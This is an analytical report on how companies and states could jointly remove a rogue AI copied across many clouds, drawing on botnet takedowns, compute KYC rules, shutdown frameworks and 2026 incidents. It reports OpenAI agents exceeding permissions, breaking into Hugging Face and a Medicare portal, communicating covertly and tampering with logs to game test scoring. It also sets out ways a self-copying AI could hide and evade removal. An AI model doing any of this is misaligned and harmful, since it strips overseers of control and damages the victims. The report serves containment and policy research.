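The sites that takedown companies never heard about needed no special defence, but one gang, known as rock-phish, designed its sites to survive removal. In *Phishing and the economics of e-crime*, Moore describes how the gang registered meaningless web addresses and connected them to a changing set of hacked computers, which forwarded visitors to a hidden server with up to 20 fake bank sites. If defenders removed one computer, the address led to another.

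The design also exploited the division of work among defenders. A registrar saw an address with no bank's name in it, and the owner of a hacked computer saw no bank pages on it. In early 2007 the gang's addresses lasted 95 hours on average, compared with 62 hours for ordinary phishing sites, even though the gang was attacking about 20 banks at once.

Moore and Clayton (2008), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, compared the number of a phishing gang's addresses that disappeared each day with the number of its computers that did. The two were only weakly correlated (0.14), which they took as a sign that the defenders were not coordinating. The numbers of computers removed and added each day were much more closely correlated (0.74), which suggests that the gang replaced them automatically. The gang later began switching each address to a new set of five computers after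 a short time, which made removing individual computers almost pointless.

### Emotet and Lumma

Police have since become much more involved in takedowns. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious programs. In May 2025, Microsoft and the US Justice Department led an operation against Lumma, a program for stealing passwords. Microsoft seized or blocked about 2,300 web addresses.

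| | Emotet, January 2021 | Lumma, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Authorities in eight countries, with Europol, the EU's police agency | Organisations in the United States and Japan, with Europol |
| When activity returned | After almost ten months | Within weeks |
| Arrests | Two people in Ukraine | None announced with the takedown |

Two cases are too few to show that more countries or more arrests lead to a longer interruption. Police also used their control of Emotet's servers to send infected computers an update that removed the program, something the Conficker group could not do.

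Few of the original Emotet infections can therefore have survived. The botnet returned because TrickBot, another criminal network, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected. TrickBot had survived a takedown attempt in 2020. The new Emotet encrypted its communications differently, but that would not have stopped police from seizing its servers again. It is therefore unclear whether its makers changed the encryption in response to the Emotet takedown.

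In July 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that Lumma attacks had nearly returned to their earlier level. Lumma's operators now relied less on Cloudflare, an American company whose services had helped hide their servers, and more on providers in Russia, which were less likely to cooperate with American authorities. They could make this change without redesigning the program.

### Hosting companies that ignore complaints

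Some hosting companies respond slowly to complaints because they are badly run or gain nothing by acting quickly. Others, known as bulletproof hosts, sell their refusal to act. Moore warned in 2007 that criminals would look for the slowest provider or the country least likely to prosecute, so a few uncooperative companies can undo much of what the others achieve. He proposed publishing a league table of response times, because customers could not tell which providers were slow. This might embarrass a careless provider, but a low ranking would advertise a bulletproof host's services to criminals.

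Defenders can sometimes stop such a company through the carriers that connect it to the internet. In November 2008, carriers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California, which disconnected the servers controlling Srizbi, one of the largest botnets for sending spam. The infected computers then looked for new addresses, much as Conficker's did, and the security company FireEye registered those addresses first. After about two weeks it could no longer afford to, and the criminals regained control, according to The Rendon Group. They did not need to redesign Srizbi, because the computers were still infected and looking for instructions.

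Cutting off a host works less well when it can find another way to connect. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company, accusing it of serving users of Lumma and other criminals. In November the Treasury said Aeza had since moved some of its infrastructure to a front company in Britain, and sanctioned that company too.

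## Who would have to act to remove a rogue AI from many clouds and countries?

No single company or government could remove a rogue AI that had copied itself to many providers in many countries. Its developer, the companies that rent out computers, the owners of hacked machines, payment firms, network operators and states each control only part of what the AI needs. At the end of 2026, cloud providers in the EU had no general duty to verify their customers, and apparently neither did those in the United States. The main advantage over farming and medicine is that fewer parties would have to agree, because a few large companies own much of the hardware that can run a capable AI.

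### What a copy needs

A copy of an AI needs its weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. It also needs suitable chips, electricity and a network connection, and either money to pay for them or stolen access to them.

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would be a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary hard disk and takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Running the model takes much more hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. Two standard servers with eight chips each would cost about $29,000 a month to rent, assuming $2.50 per chip per hour.

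The AI could therefore hide in many more places than it could run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI splits its weights across many people's own devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When governments relax their emergency measures, the program restarts the AI. The AI would run very slowly, but the case shows why stopping every running copy might not be enough. HIV treatment has a similar limitation, because the drugs do not reach the virus in dormant cells.

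### What each party can see and do

The developer can shut down its own servers without anyone else's agreement, and it could tell others how to recognise a copy. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare fast and flexible containment measures. But a developer has no control over copies on other companies' machines. It might also hesitate to announce an unconfirmed escape that would damage its business. If it had published the weights, thousands of people might be running the same file lawfully, and a provider could not tell from the file alone which copies were rogue.

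A cloud provider can see who holds an account, how they pay, which chips they use and how much data they send. It usually does not look at what customers' programs are doing, and some customers pay for encrypted computing that prevents it from looking. Contracts generally let providers suspend an account that threatens security, so they rarely need a court order. They have reason to be careful, though, because the account might belong to a hospital. Small providers have the same powers but fewer staff to investigate. Some companies resell capacity they rent from a larger provider, and the reseller may be the only one that knows the customer's name.

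The owner of a hacked machine can lawfully wipe it, but probably does not know that anything is wrong. A security company that finds the AI there generally can't delete it, because computer-crime laws forbid unauthorised access even for a good purpose. Courts can give the police permission. In April 2021 an American court let the FBI delete malicious files from hundreds of hacked email servers without asking the owners first, but the permission covered only servers in the United States.

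Payment firms can see who pays whom, and can decline payments or freeze accounts they suspect of fraud. However, a payment to a cloud provider looks like any other business expense. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes a Mastercard service that shows the merchant and both banks when an AI agent, not the cardholder, has made a purchase. A rogue AI could bypass this service by entering stolen card details on an ordinary payment page. It would not need to pay at all if it ran on hacked machines.

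Network operators can see where traffic comes from and goes, and can block an address. EU rules normally forbid them from blocking traffic, but make exceptions for network security and legal orders. Blocking an address can cut off other customers who share it, and it isolates a copy of the AI without deleting it.

A state can order any of these parties to act, and can itself seize machines or cut off a building's power, but only in its own territory. For machines abroad it has to ask another government, and formal requests for legal help often take months. The other government may doubt the evidence, or suspect a rival of using the emergency as a pretext to shut down its data centres.

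### Making providers check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that companies renting out AI computing verify who their customers are, as banks must. The US government would set a threshold of computing power, and providers would keep records of customers above it and report those that seemed high-risk. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip exports, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time.

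Heim and other colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed that providers should protect AI systems from theft, keep records of how much computing each customer used, verify what customers told them about their work, and enforce the rules by cutting off customers who broke them. For verification, providers can often distinguish training a large model from running one without reading the customer's data.

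In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required part of this. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify certain customers and be able to shut down all the resources those customers were using. The governor vetoed the bill.

These proposals mainly concern people who train powerful models, but a rogue AI would need much less computing just to run. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training that used more than 10^26 operations. The 16 chips in the earlier example would take about 200 years to do that many, even at full speed. A provider that did look at such a small customer would see a model in use, just as it would with an ordinary chatbot business.

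A rogue AI could also get past identity checks by taking over a verified customer's account or finding a person to open one for it. One person can also run many AI agents. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88. Linking each agent to a verified person would show which agents the same person runs, but no widely trusted body issues identities to AI agents.

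Good records would still speed up removal once someone found the first copy. If the AI had rented servers through 40 accounts, a shared telephone number or payment card could lead a provider from one account to the rest. This would work across several providers only if they shared their records.

### What became of the American draft rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. According to the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The checks would have applied only to foreign customers, so an AI posing as an American company might have escaped them. Another part of the draft covered foreigners who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. That part rested on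 a 2023 presidential order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The draft does not seem to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a policy database, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 guide from a company that sells identity checks, still describes the final rule as pending. That is weak evidence, but the later export rule also suggests the 2024 draft was not in force, because it would otherwise have had less of a gap to close.

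The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that later rule on 15 November (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026), and it took effect four days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule is meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting American chips that they are not allowed to buy.

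Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to such companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, across one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A restricted company could therefore run about 47 copies of the model in the earlier example before its supplier needed a licence. A rogue AI posing as a company from any other country could run as many copies as it could pay for.

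The rule may still help indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether the restrictions apply to any of their customers. According to Katten, if a data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Data centres that want American chips therefore have a reason to find out who their customers are.

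It is less clear whether the rule will last. The bureau had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed existing law was not enough. That could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

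Earlier in the year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. An American cloud company can suspend a customer who rents its chips, but it has no such control over chips that a Chinese company has bought.

### What the law required elsewhere

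European and Chinese law also deals with parts of the problem, but neither has a specific procedure for removing a rogue AI from many providers.

| | Must cloud providers verify their customers? | Other duties and powers that might help |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Apparently no general duty; the November 2026 rule requires checks aimed at restricted countries | Courts can order companies to act; California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents |
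| European Union | No general duty | Cloud providers must give authorities an early warning of significant security incidents within 24 hours; hosts can be liable for illegal content that they know about and leave up |
| China | Yes, under a 2022 law against online fraud | The government can restrict network communications in a region during a security emergency |

The EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and to fine a developer that refuses. Withdrawal would not remove copies that had already escaped. European hosts would have to act under other laws, which barely cover programs that nobody controls. A stolen model might count as illegal content, but a model with published weights probably would not.

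China's identity rule is the broadest of the three, but a rogue AI could evade it with a stolen account or a human accomplice, and it applies only to services under Chinese law. A Chinese provider's records would help investigators in Europe only if the Chinese authorities agreed to share them.

### Automatic and deliberate shutdowns

Gruetzemacher argues that different kinds of emergency need different responses. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, or people become too dependent on them, without any system trying to escape. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately resists control.

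He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, which governments and companies would install in advance. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. They interrupt the process, give people time to investigate and are easy to reset. Stopping an AI that resists would instead require a series of increasingly severe measures, each approved at a higher level of government and kept in place until someone had verified that the AI was gone. If governments lifted the measures too early, surviving copies could start again.

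He groups both kinds of measure into three classes of severity:

| Severity | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve an action |
| Class 1 | Shutting down parts of networks, denying access to computing, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing up national networks, emergency limits on computing |
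| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

Class 0 covers action up to the level of a single data centre. A rogue AI on many clouds would be beyond that, and Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down two or three data centres would rarely be enough. Class 2 measures could affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He would use them only against a threat worse than the catastrophe that the shutdown would almost certainly cause.

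Circuit-breakers are politically easier to prepare, because power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. But people have to know whether they face a rogue AI or an accident. If a government mistook a rogue AI for an accident, it might disconnect some data centres, see the trouble stop and reconnect them with copies of the AI still on the disks. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how to tell the two apart. It also does not explain how states would coordinate, although he says no country could manage a major distributed incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty.

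### Could one country do it alone?

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened humanity. He found none of them reliable.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. The walls of a data centre might protect its chips, while the power grid people depend on could fail. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

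Another option is to shut down the internet. The largest networks could withdraw the routing information that directs traffic, but nearly all of them would have to do it at once, and many are outside the United States. The system that translates names into numerical addresses may be easier to shut down, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day without those servers, but an AI could store the addresses it needed and carry on.

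Physical disconnection would be harder still. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would carry some. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

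The third option is to release other software to compete with the AI for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, but it is speculative, and software powerful enough to succeed might itself escape control.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, because he was looking for options with global reach. His results are therefore evidence against acting alone in a sudden crisis, but they don't count against coordinated local action. He concludes that fast action with partners could work better if countries planned it beforehand. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so their agreement about the limits of acting alone is not entirely independent.

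### Who could call the others together?

Even willing companies would need some way to act at the same time. Reid and colleagues consider AI agents that operate on the open internet. They write that if such an agent learned to copy itself, obtain computing and avoid shutdown, no party could enforce a shutdown everywhere. This follows partly from their definition of an open environment as one that no central authority governs. Such an authority could exist only if someone created it. They also say that some of the failures they discuss have not yet occurred at scale.

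Their account of what is missing is more useful. Financial markets have ways to halt trading, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and security teams already share warnings. But the companies that host AI agents have no forum to coordinate a halt across platforms, and no legal protection for acting jointly. It is also unclear whether a company would be protected from lawsuits by customers whose services it stopped in an emergency. A provider might therefore wait for a government order even if it believed a warning about a rogue AI.

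No organisation coordinates the companies that rent out AI chips as ICANN coordinated domain registries against the Conficker worm. Until one does, responders could spend the first hours of an emergency finding out whom to call.

Reid and colleagues also suggest limits that a company can set in advance on its own agents, such as a maximum number of copies and a maximum total spend. In the earlier example, a cap of $10,000 a month would stop an agent from renting even one set of servers with the company's money, but it wouldn't stop an agent that used stolen funds.

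### Fewer parties than in farming or medicine

India's refuge rule depended on more than 7 million cotton growers, and HIV treatment depends on tens of millions of patients taking their tablets. Cloud computing is much more concentrated. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. An agreement among these three companies could therefore cover most of the market, a larger share than a few farmers could cover of a crop.

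The suitable hardware is concentrated too. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and very few factories can make them. Unlike a farmer who saves seed, a rogue AI cannot make its own chips without a huge industry. Large providers also have full-time security staff and can suspend an account within minutes. An agreement among them would be easier to negotiate, rehearse and monitor than one among thousands of small firms.

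However, companies with a large share of the market may not host a large share of the rogue copies. Even if the copies were spread in proportion to the market, and the three companies deleted all of theirs on the same day, 40% would remain. If those copies doubled in number every week, there would be as many as before in about nine days. If 95% of the copies were deleted instead, this would take about a month. Repeating the operation at the same companies would not remove the copies elsewhere, which could keep multiplying.

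The doubling rate is an assumption, and a shortage of chips or money could make it much slower. But the AI would have a reason to avoid the three companies from the start and choose small providers, hacked machines or countries unlikely to cooperate. Lumma's operators similarly came to rely more on Russian hosts after the 2025 takedown.

Concentration also makes each mistake more harmful. The three largest providers serve hospitals, banks and governments, so a false alarm at one of them could do more harm than false alarms at a hundred small hosts. If the AI gained control of a large provider's own management systems, it might be able to create accounts, hide its use of chips and delete the records that investigators needed. The other companies and governments would then have to act without help from the provider that held the most copies.

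## What do recent exercises and incidents show about acting together in time?

In 2026, OpenAI took longer to recognise what its AI agents had done than to stop them. Its agents began breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, nine days before OpenAI realised they were responsible. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about another break-in, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. In an American crisis exercise, players who didn't know who was behind a cyberattack considered incompatible responses. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the main agreement between American AI companies and their government is voluntary.

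### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players spent two hours playing the US president's most senior security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom played in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

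In the first half, players learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

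In the first half, the best response depended on whom the players suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Partner needed at once |

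A government that had just mobilised against China would struggle to get China's help in locking down networks. Players in all four runs therefore wanted the United States to get better at identifying who is behind an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better defending critical infrastructure. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, and they doubted that the United States could shut down so many at once.

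Many players thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That is weak evidence about real emergencies, because in the scenario the AI spread worldwide before anyone identified it. Vermeer, whose paper on US options for acting alone was similarly pessimistic, also helped write the report on the exercise, so the two sources are not fully independent. The exercise also cannot show how China or a cloud company would have responded, because every player represented the US government.

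### No agreed threshold for an emergency

In the exercise, 26 deaths made the emergency clear. Early signs of a rogue AI would probably be much less clear. In its July 2025 study of preparedness for loss of control, RAND found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs mattered most. It also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

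Detection depends mostly on the developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Independent evaluators check only some of this work, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Models with public weights are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run or change a copy without telling the developer.

RAND recommended that developers agree on and practise procedures for escalating warnings, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting. Without such rules, one company might alert the authorities to the same behaviour that another treats as a software fault.

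### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

A year later, OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents before they attacked another company. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents taking a test of hacking ability. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

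After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs. Some employees already knew that the agents were communicating, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand this or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
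| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads to a new investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Accounts of the attack's length differ because they cover different periods. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days, which fits a count starting on 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. The break-in to Hugging Face's production systems took place only in the last three days of that period.

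The evidence for what happened at Hugging Face is stronger than the evidence for what happened inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a weekend intrusion before anyone had connected it to OpenAI, which fits the dates of 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday. The dates of OpenAI's internal alerts come mainly from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the outside investigators spent six days in total at the company and concentrated on the agents' behaviour.

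### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published what it knew. OpenAI was separately investigating the agents' activity and did not at first connect it to the attack.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

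The match depended on both companies keeping records and being willing to share them. If Hugging Face had kept the attack secret, OpenAI might still have found the stolen credentials, but it would have had less reason to suspect a serious break-in. In a similar case, phishing sites stayed online for days because takedown companies did not share what they knew.

Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from other companies' AI models. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. Defenders would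 lose less time if AI companies approved such access before an emergency.

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests soon after it began investigating the alert of 19 July, but finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. They then found another version from that family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. A company can overlook a model even on systems it controls, so removing copies from many companies' systems would probably be harder.

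### From the Medicare portal to the prime minister

OpenAI found the other break-in nearly two months after it happened. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an agent that OpenAI had given a task about medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

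Nobody in the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier agent runs, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released in November. OpenAI sent its first warning on 10 September, to a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

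OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, as Bot Mutiny reports in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The agency could have started looking for the flaw without a complete account. OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its suspicions on the day it made the connection, although by then the attack was already public.

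The Australian response was also slow. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the website offline that evening. They rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September. The agency had not contacted the institute when a ministerial aide texted that afternoon to ask whether it had.

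On 23 September, in New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in. The dates he gave, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart, but one is an American date and the other an Australian one, and the gap is 83 days if both are in Australian time. Bot Mutiny repeats an early press report that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI on 22 September. The released documents show several discussions on 19 September, so 22 September may refer to a scheduled call between officials and OpenAI's American security team.

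To see how much such delays could matter, suppose an AI was copying itself and the number of copies doubled every week, as in the earlier example about cloud companies.

| Delay in the Medicare case | Days | Growth in the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had recorded it | 54 | 210-fold |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency | 29 | 18-fold |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 | 2.4-fold |

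Over all 92 days, one copy would become about 9,000. The agent in the Medicare case was not copying itself, and a real AI might run out of chips or money well before then. In this example, saving a day at any stage reduces the final number by about 9%. Detection has the most room for improvement because it took longest.

OpenAI's later disclosure rules would have shortened the wait in this case. An Australian official's email of 18 September cites news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI's email. But a case that needed a longer investigation might have taken longer.

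Victims may also prefer secrecy. On the same day, the security chief of Services Australia said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the break-in without mutual consent. Keeping a flaw secret while engineers repair it can prevent others from exploiting it, but in a fast-moving emergency, secrecy could also keep other targets from learning what to look for.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

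By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four were Australian government bodies, Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

OpenAI described some of these cases as models using internet access in unintended ways, or working without what it later considered ideal restrictions, so agents did not necessarily break into all of the more than 100 organisations. In its updates on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) distinguished the much deeper break-in there from agents' use of four accounts on other services. The agents stored data in one account, used another to relay traffic and stage files, and only read information in the other two.

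The number may still rise, because OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had said that the review would take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It still considered Hugging Face the most severe case it had found. A developer that keeps such records can warn victims who noticed nothing, though not necessarily in time to prevent harm. The records would be much less useful if a copy of the AI were running on someone else's computers.

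### Why a self-copying AI would be a harder test

None of these incidents involved an AI population copying itself across cloud providers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other companies' services, but they ran in OpenAI's own test systems, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. No single company could shut down a rogue AI running on many providers' clouds.

An AI might also be harder to identify if it tried to hide. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt, but they did so to make the test's scoring system accept answers they had obtained by cheating. An AI trying to avoid removal would have reason to hide its activity from investigators as well.

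Some experts blame lax security for these incidents, and OpenAI's own findings partly support them. The company had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later tests, it found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the break-in.

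But researchers quoted by Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both explanations can be true, because better security should make escapes less frequent, but responders would still need a way to act together when one happens.

### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

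The channel could help with the problem that divided the players in RAND's exercise. If an attack seemed to come from China, American officials could ask about it before retaliating, and Chinese officials could report similar attacks on their own systems. Each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other. An agreement to exchange warnings does not commit either to shut down a data centre or share a cloud provider's records.

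Governments can also share only what they know. If the June break-in had been at a Chinese ministry, the US government could not have learned about it from OpenAI until August, when OpenAI found it. A channel between governments therefore works better if companies have to report serious incidents quickly.

### The White House accord

Four days after the announcement about China, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

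These measures might help a company respond to warnings from its own staff. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor might have asked why employees who had seen agents communicating in May had not made sure that the leaders handling the July incident understood it. But internal controls and audits do not by themselves give several companies a way to remove an AI together. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud providers, were not among the six companies that signed.

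Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The appointment gives companies a more obvious official to call, but not a joint plan for stopping a rogue AI.

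## Would incomplete action against rogue AI breed versions that are harder to remove?

Incomplete action would probably let a rogue AI survive, and it might also leave copies that are harder to remove. Selection among the copies could cause this, though probably slowly. An AI that worked out why its copies were disappearing and warned the remaining copies could adapt much faster. Nobody seems to have observed either process in an AI spreading across many hosts, so the answer depends on comparisons with biology, simple calculations and a few laboratory tests.

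### Surviving and becoming harder to remove

Suppose half of the companies hosting a rogue AI delete its copies and the other half do nothing. If the surviving copies are identical to the deleted ones, the same method will remove them, so the remedy is to get the remaining companies to use it. But if the surviving copies have changed in a way that defeats the method, getting those companies to act will not help until someone develops a new method.

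A takedown can fail because it missed some copies or because the remaining copies resist the method used, and the two failures look alike. Most of the computers still infected with Conficker a year later had old versions of it that nobody had removed, so the existing methods would have worked on them. Providing efavirenz at more clinics, by contrast, does not make it work against HIV that resists it.

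### How much coverage would be enough?

This illustration uses assumed rates. Each copy of an AI makes new copies at a rate of 0.10 a day, or one every ten days on average. Cooperating hosts remove each copy at a rate of 0.50 a day, so a copy there lasts two days on average. Other hosts never remove any. Let the coverage, c, be the share of suitable computers that belong to cooperating hosts, and suppose that new copies land on suitable computers at random.

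If there are x copies at cooperating hosts and y elsewhere, x changes each day by 0.10c(x + y) − 0.50x, and y grows by 0.10(1 − c)(x + y). Once the ratio of x to y settles, the total population grows at a daily rate of √(0.09 − 0.05c) − 0.2.

| Coverage | Doubling time if copies land at random | Share of copies at uncooperative hosts | Doubling time if copies choose uncooperative hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
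| None | 7 days | 100% | 7 days |
| 50% | 13 days | 91% | 7 days |
| 90% | 57 days | 82% | 7 days |
| 99% | 556 days | 80% | 7 days |

High coverage gives defenders much more time if copies land on hosts at random. But even at 99% coverage, the number of copies keeps rising because those on the remaining 1% of hosts never disappear. At full coverage, it would halve in less than two days.

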